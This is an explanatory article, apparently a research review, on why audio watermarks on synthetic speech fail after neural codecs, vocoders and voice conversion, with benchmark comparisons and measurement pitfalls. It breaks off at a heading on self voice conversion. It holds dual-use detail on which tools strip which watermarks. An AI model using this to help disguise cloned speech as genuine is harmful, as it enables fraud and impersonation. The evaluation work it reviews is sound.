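# How neural codecs, vocoders and voice conversion remove audio watermarks

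## How audio watermarks work and why neural codecs erase them

An audio watermark is a hidden signal that lets software recognise a recording, though listeners hear little or nothing of it. Researchers have worked on watermarks since the 1990s, mostly to protect copyright. Much of the interest has since moved to synthetic speech, which people can no longer reliably tell from a human voice. *AudioMarkBench* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a scammer who imitated President Biden in robocalls during the New Hampshire primary and then faced a $6 million fine and felony charges. If the company behind a speech generator watermarks all its output, anyone with the matching detector can identify that speech later.

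The alternative, a classifier that looks for traces of synthesis in unmarked audio, is fragile. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested one on Voicebox, a speech generator. The classifier separated Voicebox output from real recordings without error. But its accuracy fell to 70% when Voicebox had filled in only 30% of the speech and the real recordings had first gone through a vocoder, a network that generates a waveform from a spectrogram. The classifier had apparently learned to recognise vocoder artefacts. Watermark detection stayed perfect on the same clips. The European Union now also requires marking. The AI Act's labelling rules for companies that make or use AI took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Constantin's *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (2026), and technical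 marking of text, images, audio and video became compulsory on 2 December, according to iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026).

A watermark is useful only if it lasts as long as the recording circulates. Resynthesis, in which a network reduces the recording to a compact description and generates the sound anew, is the hardest process for it to survive. Neural codecs do this to compress audio, and vocoders and voice conversion models do it too. Someone who wants to pass off synthetic speech as genuine may resynthesise it on purpose. O'Reilly, Pardo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep Audio Watermarks Are Shallow* that watermarks may also be removed unintentionally, if a media platform adopts a low-bitrate neural codec because it saves bandwidth and sounds good, and the codec strips them from synthetic audio.

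### The embedder and the detector

Most audio watermarks are post-hoc, meaning that a program adds them to finished audio, usually as a very quiet change to the waveform or the spectrogram. Modern schemes use two neural networks. The embedder takes a recording and returns a nearly identical one that contains the mark. The detector takes any recording and returns a score for the presence of a mark, a message of some number of bits, or both. A watermark that carries no message is called zero-bit. If there is a message, the detector can compare the bits it reads with the expected bits and count a close enough match as a detection. O'Reilly and colleagues note that this assumes unmarked audio yields every possible message equally often. If it doesn't, false alarms become more frequent than calculated.

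Developers train the two networks together. A simulator between them damages the marked audio with noise, filters, MP3 compression and similar processing, and the training penalises both audible changes and failures to read the mark. The mark therefore becomes robust to the kinds of damage the simulator applies. Whether it survives other kinds is unknown until someone tests it.

Making a watermark more robust requires a louder mark or a shorter message. In *WavMark*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) cut the message from 32 bits per second to 2 and let the mark become about 3 decibels stronger, and the average share of misread bits fell from 2.35% to 0.08%.

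### AudioSeal, WavMark and Timbre

AudioSeal, which San Roman and colleagues developed at Meta, works directly on the waveform. The embedder computes a waveform *δ* of the same length as the recording *s* and adds the two, so the marked recording is *s* + *δ*. To keep *δ* inaudible, the training splits both waveforms into frequency bands and short time windows and measures how loud the mark is relative to the speech in each cell. Most of the penalty falls on the cells where the mark stands out most, so the mark ends up strong where the voice can cover it and weak elsewhere. The detector returns a probability for every sample, 16,000 per second, and the average over the clip determines whether it counts as marked. During training, the developers replaced stretches of marked audio with silence, the original or other recordings, so the detector can also locate a marked passage inside a longer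 clip. The mark can also carry a 16-bit message.

WavMark, from Microsoft Research Asia and Renmin University, works on the spectrogram, which a short-time Fourier transform computes from brief overlapping windows of the recording. For each window and frequency, the spectrogram gives a magnitude (how strong that frequency is) and a phase (where the wave is in its cycle). WavMark turns the message into an array of the same shape and passes the spectrogram and the array through eight invertible blocks. Each block adds a function of the message to the audio, then updates the message from the result. Each step has an exact inverse, so the detector is the same network run backwards. In practice the inversion is only approximate, because the marked recording contains only the audio half of the network's output and the detector has to substitute random noise for the other half.

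WavMark embeds 32 bits in each second of audio. Ten form a fixed synchronisation pattern and 22 carry the message. The pattern marks where each one-second segment begins, which would otherwise be unknown in a trimmed recording. The detector moves through the audio in steps of a twentieth of a second, decoding at each one until ten of the bits match the pattern.

Timbre changes only the magnitudes in the spectrogram and restores the original phase when it rebuilds the waveform. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Voice Cloning Attacks via Timbre Watermarking*, repeat the same mark along the whole time axis, and their detector averages what it finds over time before decoding, so cropping or stretching the recording does little harm to the mark. Unusually, they designed the scheme so that a voice cloned from marked speech would also carry the mark. Their training simulator therefore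 reduces the audio to a mel spectrogram, a coarser spectrogram whose bands follow human pitch perception, and rebuilds a waveform from it with an algorithm that estimates the missing phase. This is a simple kind of resynthesis, and WavMark's ten simulated distortions include nothing like it.

All these marks are quiet. O'Reilly and colleagues put typical post-hoc marks 20 to 30 dB below the speech. Every 10 dB is a factor of ten in power, so such a mark has between a hundredth and a thousandth of the speech's power. *A Comprehensive Real-World Assessment of Audio Watermarking Algorithms* (Özer, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports 21.9 dB for Timbre, 22.7 dB for AudioSeal and 35.9 dB for WavMark on a mixture of speech, music and environmental sound, or roughly 1/155, 1/190 and 1/3,900 of the audio's power.

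A weaker watermark is not necessarily harder to hear. In a listening test by San Roman and colleagues, recordings marked with AudioSeal scored 77 out of 100, those marked with WavMark scored 72, and unmarked recordings scored 80, although AudioSeal's mark was 12 dB stronger than WavMark's. The margins of error overlap, so the test does not show that AudioSeal is better, but it does show how much the voice can help mask a watermark.

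### What a neural codec does to a recording

Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *LATENT-MARK*, write the passage through a neural codec as one formula:

R(s) = D(Q(E(s)))

Here *s* is the original recording, *E* the encoder, *Q* the quantizer, *D* the decoder and *R(s)* the output recording. A good example is the version of EnCodec for audio with 24,000 samples per second, which *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression* (Défossez, Copet and colleagues, 2022) presented.

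The encoder shortens the signal in four stages, by factors of 2, 4, 5 and 8, for a total factor of 320. This leaves 75 frames per second. Each frame is a vector of 128 numbers (*EnCodecMAE*, 2023), and the sequence of these vectors is the recording's latent representation.

The quantizer then uses residual vector quantization to replace each vector with entries from fixed lists, or codebooks. It finds the entry in the first codebook nearest to the vector and subtracts it, leaving an error, or residual. It then finds the entry in a second codebook nearest to that residual, subtracts again, and so on. The code contains only the codebook positions of the chosen entries. To decode, the codec adds the chosen entries for each vector and passes the sums to the decoder, whose structure mirrors the encoder's, to generate a waveform.

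Uncompressed audio at 24,000 samples per second and 16 bits per sample takes 384 kilobits per second (kbps). An EnCodec codebook has 1,024 entries, so identifying one takes 10 bits. At 75 frames per second, each codebook uses 750 bits per second, and eight codebooks use 6 kbps, a 64-fold reduction. Each frame of 320 samples shrinks from 5,120 bits to 80.

A toy example with single numbers in place of vectors shows how this affects a watermark. Suppose the encoder outputs 0.83, the first codebook contains 0, 0.5 and 1, and the second contains −0.2, 0 and 0.2. The nearest entry in the first codebook is 1, which leaves a residual of −0.17. The nearest entry in the second is −0.2, so the decoder receives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If a watermark nudges the encoder's output to 0.84, the quantizer picks the same two entries and the decoder again receives 0.8, so no detector could recover the nudge from that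 number. A nudge survives only if it changes one of the quantizer's choices, either because it is large or because the original value is close to a boundary between entries.

More codebooks make the rounding finer and should let more of a faint mark through. Juvela (2026), in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, found this pattern with AudioSeal. At a threshold where 1% of unmarked clips triggered the detector, it recognised 99.2% of marked clips after EnCodec at 12 kbps and 62.7% at 6 kbps.

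Both rounding and the decoder contribute to the loss of watermarks. EnCodec is trained to keep the waveform and spectrogram close to the original's and to produce output that a second set of networks cannot distinguish from real recordings. Matching the waveform penalizes the loss of a watermark only slightly, because the watermark has a hundredth of the recording's power. Some newer codecs are trained without even this small penalty. Juvela notes that Mimi has no reconstruction losses and relies on the networks that judge realism. Its decoder has to produce a convincing recording of the same speech, but the exact waveform can differ. In the waveforms shown in the Latent-Mark paper, an AudioSeal-marked recording lay almost exactly on top of its original, whereas one pass through SNAC, another neural codec, visibly changed both amplitude and phase.

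### Why MP3 is gentler

Watermarks usually survive MP3 compression, even though MP3 also discards what people do not hear. A conventional codec like MP3 uses a fixed mathematical transform to split the sound into frequency components, then stores the less audible ones coarsely or drops them. The decoder reverses the transform to produce a damaged copy of the original waveform. A watermark spread over many components remains in those that the codec stored well.

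Bitrate alone does not explain the difference. O'Reilly and colleagues compressed 200 watermarked speech clips with MP3 and with EnCodec, both at 24 kbps. After MP3, the detectors found all the WavMark and Timbre watermarks, again at a 1% false-alarm rate. After EnCodec, they found 68% of the Timbre watermarks and none of the WavMark ones.

Training explains some of this, since WavMark and AudioSeal were both trained on simulated MP3 compression. It cannot explain all of it, because Timbre was trained without MP3 and its marks also survived MP3 intact. Timbre's training did include a harsher distortion, which might account for that. But the distortion was a form of resynthesis, and EnCodec still erased about a third of Timbre's marks.

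### Competition for the same detail

Özer and colleagues conclude from such results that watermarks and neural codecs generally "compete for the same space". Watermark designers hide signals in detail that listeners do not notice, while codec designers save bits by discarding that same detail. A perfect codec would therefore remove even a perfectly inaudible watermark, because by definition it leaves out everything inaudible. Compression is also usually the last step before a recording is distributed, so it can erase a watermark added earlier.

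O'Reilly and colleagues describe the same conflict at the level of the signal. A low-bitrate speech codec drops the fine structure of the spectrum when it encodes and generates a plausible replacement when it decodes. The new detail sounds natural and is in the right place, but the watermark was in the detail that the codec dropped.

The argument is strong against the post-hoc marks described so far, but it rests on two assumptions that do not always hold. One is that the codec is perfect, which existing codecs are not. At 24 kbps, EnCodec retains enough inaudible detail that O'Reilly and colleagues still detected every AudioSeal mark.

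The more important assumption is that an unnoticeable change must lie in unnecessary detail. A codec's code has room for a watermark, since WavMark's 32 bits per second would take up about half a percent of a 6 kbps code and a zero-bit mark needs less. But these schemes put the mark in parts of the signal that the code does not represent. O'Reilly and colleagues point out that they leave pitch, pronunciation and timing unchanged. A speech codec has to preserve all three. Yet a sentence can sound equally natural with a slightly different melody or rhythm, and a listener who has never heard the original has nothing to compare it with. A mark made of such differences could go unnoticed and still be hard for a codec to discard without reproducing the speech less accurately.

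So a watermark can survive resynthesis if it lies in what the codec keeps. The Latent-Mark paper applies this by shifting the latent representation. Juvela suggests that training against codecs with very low bitrates has a similar effect, because the narrow code forces the mark into "a more integral part of the signal". This is a possible explanation for the better detection rates, but the experiments did not examine where in the signal the marks were.

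## How to measure whether a watermark has survived

A watermark's survival rate depends partly on how the tester measures it. The same marked clips, passed through the same codec, can score close to 100% under one scoring rule and close to zero under another. To compare two results, a reader needs to know what each tester counted as success, where they set the detection threshold, and which versions of the codec and watermark they ran.

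### What counts as success

The least demanding test is detection, where the detector only has to tell marked clips from unmarked ones. Testers usually report the detection rate at 1% false alarms, which is the share of marked clips the detector finds when its threshold is set so that 1% of unmarked clips trigger it. If the watermark carries a message, they may also report bit accuracy, the share of bits the detector reads correctly. Guessing gives about 50%. Full-message accuracy is stricter because it counts only the clips whose whole message is read without error. Detection is enough for a platform that labels synthetic speech, but tracing a clip to the account that generated it requires reading the message.

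Suppose each clip carries a known 16-bit message, and the tester counts a clip as detected if at least 14 bits match. On unmarked audio, each decoded bit is effectively a coin toss. Of the 65,536 possible outcomes, 120 match exactly 14 bits, 16 match 15 and one matches all 16, so 0.21% of unmarked clips trigger a false alarm. Accepting 13 bits adds 560 outcomes and raises the rate to 1.06%. Suppose a codec damages the watermark so that each bit has a 75% chance of being right, independently of the others. About 40% of marked clips then match at least 13 bits, about 20% match at least 14, and 1% match all 16.

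In practice, bit errors are often not independent. If half the clips kept their message intact and the decoder could only guess the bits in the other half, bit accuracy would again be 75%, but full-message accuracy would be 50% instead of 1%. Bit accuracy alone therefore cannot show how many clips are still traceable.

AudioSeal needs separate figures for detection and message recovery, because its detector has a separate output for each. According to AudioSeal's documentation, the message has no influence on detection, and the detector returns random bits if it finds no watermark. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger, 2026) therefore counts a message as recovered only if the detector also found the watermark.

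Even "detection rate" means different things in different papers. *NeuMark* (Wu, Huang and Toda, 2026) uses it for an average of the detector's scores, where 0.5 means that marked and unmarked clips score alike. Timbre scores only 0.70 on untouched marked audio, although its detector reads every bit correctly.

### Where to set the threshold

Some testers set the threshold once, on clean audio, and keep it for every codec. In AudioMarkBench, Liu and colleagues chose the lowest threshold that kept both false alarms and missed watermarks under 1%, which was 14 of 16 bits for AudioSeal's message and 13 of 16 for Timbre's. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (Lee, Jeong and Liu, 2026) also sets its thresholds on unmarked speech and leaves them unchanged. A fixed threshold shows how a detector would behave in deployment, where the codec a clip has been through is usually unknown.

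Others set a new threshold for each transformation, using marked and unmarked clips that have gone through it. O'Reilly and colleagues did this because a fixed threshold can push error rates to their limits and hide how much transformations differ in strength. Their figures show whether the detector's scores still separate marked from unmarked audio, even if its usual threshold no longer does. The figures can therefore be better than a deployed detector would achieve.

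*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) uses a third rule to set the detection threshold in its robustness results for AudioSeal. For each edit, the testers chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on 10,000 marked and 10,000 unmarked clips. The false-alarm rate therefore differs from edit to edit, and a detector that can't tell marked clips from unmarked ones still gets 50% accuracy.

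Whatever the rule, the tester has to put unmarked audio through the codec too, because regeneration changes its scores as well. Brulec and colleagues kept AudioSeal's own threshold, which gave no false alarms on unprocessed speech. After EnCodec, the detector flagged 3.0% of unmarked clips at 6 kbps and 7.6% at 1.5 kbps. It flagged 26.9% of marked clips at 1.5 kbps, so even if half of all clips were marked, more than one alarm in five would be false. The detection rate alone would not show this. Genuine recordings also pass through codecs, so a platform that relied on this detector would label some of them as synthetic.

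Calculated false-alarm rates need the same caution. Chen and colleagues put the chance that their WavMark tool mistakes unmarked audio for marked at 1 in 65,536, because it looks for a fixed 16-bit pattern. That figure is for a single attempt, but a detector that moves through a ten-second clip in 0.05-second steps makes 181 attempts, so the chance for the clip could be as high as 0.28%.

A 1% false-alarm rate is also lenient. O'Reilly and colleagues note that large services may need a rate below 0.1%, which is too low to measure with their 200 unmarked clips. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) requires enough matching bits that an unmarked file matches a given key by chance at most once in a million. A single 16-bit message cannot meet this standard, which takes at least 20 bits, because even a perfect 16-bit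 match happens by chance once in 65,536 tries.

### Codec, release and recording

A description of a test needs to include the codec's version as well as its name, because results can differ between versions. Descript Audio Codec (DAC), another neural codec, has versions for audio sampled at 16, 24 and 44.1 kHz (thousand samples per second). Wu and colleagues ran two of them on the same speech. After the 24 kHz version, AudioSeal had a score of 0.98 on their detection scale and a bit accuracy of 85%. After the 16 kHz version, the score was 0.60 and the bit accuracy 31%. They do not give DAC's bitrates, so the two versions may have differed in bitrate as well as sample rate.

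The version of the watermark tested also matters. AudioSeal's documentation lists version 0.1.2 (February 2024), version 0.2 (December 2024) and a separate model for streaming audio. WavMark's public tool uses 16 of its 32 bits for the synchronisation pattern, instead of the original 10.

Both schemes work at a sample rate of 16 kHz, which captures no frequencies above 8 kHz. To watermark studio recordings, O'Reilly and colleagues split off the higher frequencies, marked the rest and recombined the two. A tester who leaves out the upper band gives the codec less sound to encode. Clip length also matters, because detectors that average over time have more audio to average in a longer clip.

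### Whether the speech is still usable

A survival test should also measure how the processing affected audio quality, because a recording with no watermark but ruined speech is of little use to someone who wants to pass it off as genuine. ViSQOL, a common measure, compares the spectrogram of the processed recording with that of a reference and estimates how listeners would rate it, from 1 to 5. Liu and colleagues treat 3 or more as good quality.

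Measures that compare waveforms sample by sample are misleading here. In scale-invariant signal-to-noise ratio (SI-SNR), every departure from the reference waveform except a change of volume counts as noise. A 500 Hz tone that arrives half a millisecond late sounds the same, but it is a quarter of a cycle out of step, so its SI-SNR indicates no resemblance to the original. Neural codecs cause many small shifts like this. Brulec and colleagues passed unmarked speech through EnCodec's encoder and decoder without rounding and measured an SI-SNR of 9 dB, equivalent to adding noise with an eighth of the speech's power. The same audio scored 4.36 on ViSQOL, almost the same as the 4.41 for speech marked with AudioSeal, whose SI-SNR was 27 dB.

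PESQ, an older measure of speech quality, tolerates more, but O'Reilly and colleagues avoid it because its scores match listeners' judgments poorly when processing disturbs the exact alignment, for example by changing the speed. Kazempourradi and colleagues add that PESQ was designed for telephone speech and that the International Telecommunication Union withdrew it in January 2024 in favour of a successor. ViSQOL also needs a matching reference, so it is a poor choice for voice conversion that changes the timing.

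O'Reilly and colleagues use three measures that do not need the waveforms to line up:

- **Transcription errors:** a speech recogniser transcribes the clip before and after processing, and the tester counts the characters that differ.
- **Speaker similarity:** a speaker-recognition network turns each clip into a vector, and the tester computes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Identical directions give 1.
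- **Predicted opinion score:** a network called SQUIM predicts the rating that listeners would give, from 1 to 5. It uses another recording as a standard of quality, and that recording need not contain the same words.

After EnCodec at 24 kbps, the transcripts were nearly identical, speaker similarity was 0.92 and the predicted score was 4.79, so by these measures the speech was still usable. However, speaker similarity can fall even when the voice has not changed. Removing everything above 4 kHz lowered it to 0.79, although the speaker was obviously the same person. A low value is a reason to listen to the clips, but it does not prove that the voice has changed.

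### Conflicting results for one codec

Published results for DAC show how much these choices matter. RAW-Bench, by Özer and colleagues, suggests that DAC destroys AudioSeal's message, but O'Reilly and colleagues still detected every AudioSeal mark. For WavMark, two papers report no detections, while Juvela and colleagues report 99%.

| Test | DAC version | Audio | AudioSeal | WavMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
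| Özer and colleagues | 44.1 kHz, 7–9 codebooks | Speech, music, environmental sound | 52–53% bit accuracy, no full messages | 0% bit accuracy, no full messages |
| O'Reilly and colleagues | 44.1 kHz, 8 kbps | Studio speech, 5 seconds | 100% detection | 0% detection |
| Brulec and colleagues | 44.1 kHz, 7–9 codebooks | Audiobook speech, 3 seconds | 55–91% detection, 48–90% full messages | 0% detection, no full messages |
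| Juvela and colleagues | 24 kHz, 8 kbps | Audiobook speech, up to 10 seconds | 100% detection | 99% detection |

**WavMark.** Brulec and colleagues counted a WavMark clip as detected only if all 16 bits of the synchronisation pattern matched. Juvela and colleagues made the detector's task much easier. They put a known 32-bit code into each second of audio, told the detector where each second began, averaged the readings over the whole clip and scored the share of bits that matched.

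Wu and colleagues' results suggest how much these two rules can differ. After the 24 kHz version of DAC, WavMark kept 91% of its bits but scored 0.55 for detection, barely above chance. If each bit independently has a 91% chance of being correct, all 16 bits of a pattern will be correct in about 22% of attempts. A rule that requires at least 24 of 32 known bits to match would find the mark more than 99% of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 0.35%. So the detection rule could explain most of the gap even if the codec did the same damage in both tests.

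The codec probably did not do the same damage in all four papers, because Juvela and colleagues used the 24 kHz version and the other three papers used the 44.1 kHz version, which encodes a wider range of frequencies at a similar bitrate. With the 16 kHz version, Wu and colleagues measured WavMark's bit accuracy at exactly 50%, which is chance, so knowing the segment positions would not have helped there. None of the tests with the 44.1 kHz version reports WavMark's bit accuracy at known positions, so we don't know how much of the watermark is left. The zero from O'Reilly and colleagues is also harder to interpret than the one from Brulec and colleagues, because O'Reilly and colleagues score WavMark by its match with a known message and describe the synchronisation bits as an optional aid.

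RAW-Bench reports a bit accuracy of 0% for WavMark, which is too low to come from guessing. A guessing detector would get about half the bits right, and would get all 16 wrong in only one clip in 65,536. If a detector really read every bit wrong, it would be as informative as a perfect one, because flipping its answers would give the message. AudioSeal comes close to this when the waveform is turned upside down. Özer and colleagues measured 18% bit accuracy in that case, so flipping the bits would give 82%.

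A more likely explanation for WavMark is that its decoder found no synchronisation pattern and returned no message, and the benchmark counted every missing bit as wrong. This is an inference, because Özer and colleagues do not describe how they scored missing messages. If it is correct, the 0% reflects a failure to synchronise, and many of the message bits may have survived.

AudioSeal's 100% detection and 52% bit accuracy are compatible because they come from different outputs of the detector. DAC may leave enough of the watermark to detect, but not enough to decode its message.

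The lower detection rates that Brulec and colleagues report have a plausible explanation too. Their rate was 55% with seven DAC codebooks and 91% with nine, which is the full 8 kbps for this version of the codec. They also kept AudioSeal's own threshold, which no unmarked clip crossed after DAC. A lower threshold that allowed 1% false alarms might have caught many of the marks they missed. O'Reilly and colleagues set their threshold that way and detected every mark at 8 kbps.

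The full-message results, however, do conflict. With the same DAC version and range of codebooks, and 16-bit messages, Brulec and colleagues recovered between 48% and 90% of the messages, while Özer and colleagues recovered none. The music and environmental sounds in RAW-Bench cannot explain the difference, because the benchmark also contains speech, including recordings from the collection that O'Reilly and colleagues used. If many of the speech clips had kept their messages, the overall figure would be above zero.

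The AudioSeal release or the audio bandwidth may explain the difference, but neither paper tests either explanation. Brulec and colleagues used AudioSeal 0.2.0, while Özer and colleagues say only that they used publicly available weights. Brulec and colleagues also watermarked speech at 16 kHz before resampling it, so DAC received nothing above 8 kHz and could use its whole code for the band that held the watermark. RAW-Bench starts from full-band recordings. Running the same speech through DAC with both AudioSeal releases, with and without the upper band, would separate the two effects.

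## What codecs, vocoders and voice conversion do to existing watermarks

AudioMarkBench (2024) was the first large comparison. Liu and colleagues took 20,000 clips from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, and 20,000 from Common Voice, balanced across 25 languages, both sexes and four age groups. No clip was longer than five seconds. They marked every clip separately with AudioSeal, Timbre and WavMark, then applied twelve common kinds of processing, including two neural codecs, EnCodec at 1.5 to 24 kbps and SoundStream with 4 to 16 codebooks.

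Both codecs could make the detectors miss a very high share of watermarked clips while ViSQOL stayed at 3 or more. Across all twelve kinds of processing, AudioSeal held up best and WavMark worst. After EnCodec processing, the detectors missed more of the women's watermarked clips than the men's, and AudioSeal raised more false alarms on the women's unwatermarked clips.

Other studies agree less with the benchmark's findings on conventional codecs. Liu and colleagues reported that MP3 could remove WavMark's watermarks without spoiling the sound, and that Opus also removed watermarks effectively. But O'Reilly and colleagues later detected every AudioSeal, Timbre and WavMark watermark after Opus compression at 24 kbps. After MP3 compression, Kazempourradi and colleagues read all of WavMark's bits correctly, and Brulec and colleagues detected 97% of WavMark clips at 32 kbps. The 2024 benchmark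 used bitrates as low as 8 kbps for MP3 and 16 kbps for Opus, which may explain part of the difference. Low bitrates do not explain why Özer and colleagues, who used MP3 at 64 kbps and above, recovered the full WavMark message from only about a third of their clips.

### Had AudioSeal met EnCodec before?

Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to the schemes not having been trained on these codecs. That is probably wrong for AudioSeal and EnCodec. In the main text of the AudioSeal paper, San Roman and colleagues list training distortions that include filters, echo, noise, speed changes and MP3, but not EnCodec. Their appendix does include EnCodec, with 16 codebooks (12 kbps), in a list of edits for training and evaluation. Most entries in that list have separate settings for training and evaluation, but EnCodec has only one, so the appendix doesn't quite settle whether AudioSeal was trained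 on it. Later authors have interpreted the appendix to mean that it was, and Brulec and colleagues state this outright.

AudioSeal's network design also comes from EnCodec. At 12 kbps, San Roman and colleagues detected 98% of clips watermarked with AudioSeal, with a 1% false alarm rate, while WavMark's detector did no better than guessing. They got similar results on synthetic audio, with 95% accuracy on music generated by MusicGen.

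This protection seems narrow. AudioMarkBench tested bitrates down to an eighth of that one, and AudioSeal's watermarks weaken as EnCodec's bitrate falls. Changing the version of EnCodec can also be enough to remove them. *Watermarking Training Data of Music Generation Models* (2024) reports that detection accuracy fell to 57% after audio passed through the version that MusicGen uses to encode music.

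### Codec design matters as well as bitrate

In 2025, O'Reilly and colleagues tested many more codecs on their 200 marked and 200 unmarked clips of studio speech from ten men and ten women. They added two schemes, MaskMark and Collaborative Watermark, to AudioSeal, WavMark and Timbre. MaskMark multiplies the spectrogram's magnitudes by a pattern that carries the message. Collaborative Watermark uses a vocoder that generates speech already containing the mark, instead of adding the mark to a finished waveform. They tested a version whose training included DAC.

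WavMark's detection rate was 0% after each of the eight neural codecs. The table gives the other schemes' detection rates at a 1% false alarm rate and the similarity of the speaker's voice before and after the codec.

| Codec | kbps | AudioSeal | Timbre | MaskMark | Collaborative | Speaker similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 24 | 100% | 68% | 15% | 26% | 0.92 |
| ESC | 9 | 100% | 99% | 25% | 69% | 0.96 |
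| DAC | 8 | 100% | 92% | 22% | 69% | 0.93 |
| Spectral Codec | 6.9 | 1% | 56% | 64% | 59% | 0.95 |
| FACodec | 4.8 | 0% | 1% | 3% | 44% | 0.88 |
| SpeechTokenizer | 4 | 0% | 3% | 4% | 37% | 0.85 |
| TiCodec | 3 | 1% | 2% | 3% | 41% | 0.77 |
| EnCodec (VoiceCraft version) | 2.2 | 1% | 6% | 7% | 2% | 0.88 |

Bitrate only partly explains these results. AudioSeal drops from 100% after DAC at 8 kbps to 1% after Spectral Codec at 6.9 kbps, while MaskMark rises from 22% to 64%. Timbre does better after DAC than after EnCodec, although EnCodec's bitrate was three times as high.

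A likely reason is that Spectral Codec compresses a spectrogram and then generates a new waveform to fit it. AudioSeal's mark is a waveform added to the speech, so the new waveform may not preserve it. MaskMark and Timbre change the magnitudes, which a spectrogram records. O'Reilly and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their results for vocoders, which also work from spectrograms, show the same difference between the watermarks.

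At 4.8 kbps and below, AudioSeal, Timbre and MaskMark are close to useless, but the speech remains usable. Transcripts differed by about 1% of characters, and predicted opinion scores were between 4.59 and 4.79 out of 5. In tests by O'Reilly and colleagues, Collaborative Watermark keeps a detection rate of 37% to 44% under three of the four codecs, and with 200 clips the sampling error is only about 7 percentage points. Their results therefore don't support their conclusion that low-bitrate codecs bring detection to near zero for every scheme they tested. Only the 2.2 kbps version of EnCodec, which comes from the speech editor VoiceCraft, defeats every scheme.

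Collaborative Watermark is not necessarily the safest choice. Its detection rate was only 64% after MP3 compression, while the other four schemes stayed at 100%, and it fell to zero when a filter removed everything above 4 kHz.

Tests from 2026 agree with much of this, but not all. Brulec and colleagues also found no AudioSeal or WavMark marks after TiCodec. In *The Vulnerability of Neural Audio Watermarks under Speech Enhancement* (2026), Zhong, Wang and colleagues ran 200 audiobook clips through EnCodec at 24 kbps. As in the earlier tests, they detected every AudioSeal mark and at most a tenth of the WavMark ones. But at most 10% of the Timbre marks survived, compared with 68% in O'Reilly and colleagues' tests. The recordings differed, and the bandwidth that reached the codec may also have differed, but neither paper isolates the cause. Zhong and colleagues also tested Perth, the default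 watermark in Resemble AI's speech generator Chatterbox, which had a detection rate of 60%.

### What retraining repaired

If a codec defeats a watermark, the obvious remedy is to include that codec in the watermark's training. Özer and colleagues tried this in RAW-Bench in 2025. They started with the public versions of AudioSeal, Timbre, WavMark and SilentCipher, which hides its message in the middle frequencies. The test audio came from nine collections of uncompressed recordings, and the 20 distortions included EnCodec and DAC.

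The type of audio made little difference. Averaged over the harsher settings of all the distortions, AudioSeal's bit accuracy was 91% each for speech, music and environmental sound, although its developers had trained it only on speech. The two neural codecs, EnCodec and DAC, damaged the watermarks most. At the harsher settings, full-message accuracy after EnCodec was 65% for AudioSeal and zero for the other three schemes. After DAC, it was zero for all four.

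Özer and colleagues then retrained AudioSeal and SilentCipher with all the distortions, including both codecs. This greatly reduced some weaknesses. AudioSeal had never recovered the full message from a waveform turned upside down, but after retraining it did so in 72% of clips. SilentCipher's full-message accuracy after MP3 compression rose from 14% to 85%.

Against neural codecs the gains were modest:

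- **AudioSeal:** full-message accuracy after EnCodec rose from 65% to 79%. After DAC, bit accuracy rose from 52% to 60%, but the detector still read no message in full.
- **SilentCipher:** full-message accuracy rose from zero to 6% after EnCodec and stayed at zero after DAC.

AudioSeal's retrained mark was about 1 dB quieter than the original, so its improvement did not come from a louder mark. SilentCipher's improvement may have, because Özer and colleagues deliberately let its mark grow 17 dB stronger, about 54 times the power. EnCodec still destroyed 94% of SilentCipher's messages.

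They take this as a sign of a fundamental conflict between watermarks and neural codecs, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one training recipe. Neural codecs were one of six equally weighted categories of distortion, so they probably made up only about a sixth of what the networks had to withstand. Most of the training audio was also music. In later experiments by Juvela, the choice of codec used in training strongly affected which other codecs a mark could survive.

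### Vocoders

The mel spectrogram from which a vocoder usually works contains no phase, so many different waveforms fit it. A mark that depends on the exact waveform therefore has little chance. A mark in the strength of the bands can pass through, provided the mel spectrogram is fine enough to record it. Training works against the mark as well. Vocoders learn from clean speech, so they tend to produce clean speech and leave out unfamiliar traces, as Özer, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Self Voice Conversion as an Attack against Neural Audio Watermarking*, point out. (Özer also led the work on RAW-Bench.)

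Vocoders are a standard part of speech generators, but O'Reilly and colleagues think a recording that is already watermarked would be put through another vocoder only if someone wanted to remove the watermark. They tested five vocoders on their 200 clips. WavMark's detection rate was 0% after every vocoder, and AudioSeal's ranged from 0% after DiffWave to 47% after BigVGAN2. Timbre's stayed between 80% and 100%. MaskMark's was at least 93% after four of the vocoders but 38% after HiFi-GAN.

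The 2026 study tested four vocoders on audiobook speech and measured bit accuracy. It covered AudioSeal, Timbre, an older non-neural scheme that adjusts low-frequency components of the sound, and two newer schemes, WMCodec and VoiceMark. WMCodec is a neural codec with a built-in watermark. VoiceMark embeds its message in the part of a latent representation that describes the speaker, and its training simulated voice cloning. Bit accuracy was 81% to 99% for Timbre and at least 94% for VoiceMark. It fell to between 46% and 52%, about chance, for AudioSeal, WMCodec and the older scheme.

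Özer and colleagues attribute Timbre's result to HiFi-GAN, which they call its native vocoder. Their figure of 99% after HiFi-GAN fits this, but Timbre also kept 97% of its bits after WaveGlow, a vocoder of a different design, and HiFi-GAN hurt Timbre more than any other vocoder in the 2025 test. A more general explanation that fits both sets of results is that Timbre's mark lies in the magnitudes and its training included rebuilding speech from a mel spectrogram.

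Zhong and colleagues found the same division with BigVGAN v2, which left every Timbre and Perth mark detectable but removed at least 90% of AudioSeal's and WavMark's. In the 2025 test, 47% of AudioSeal's marks had survived this vocoder, but Zhong and colleagues kept the detection threshold at or above AudioSeal's usual 0.5, so they would have missed weaker traces. They also report that generative denoisers and diffusion models, which regenerate speech in other ways, can remove marks.

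### Self voice conversion

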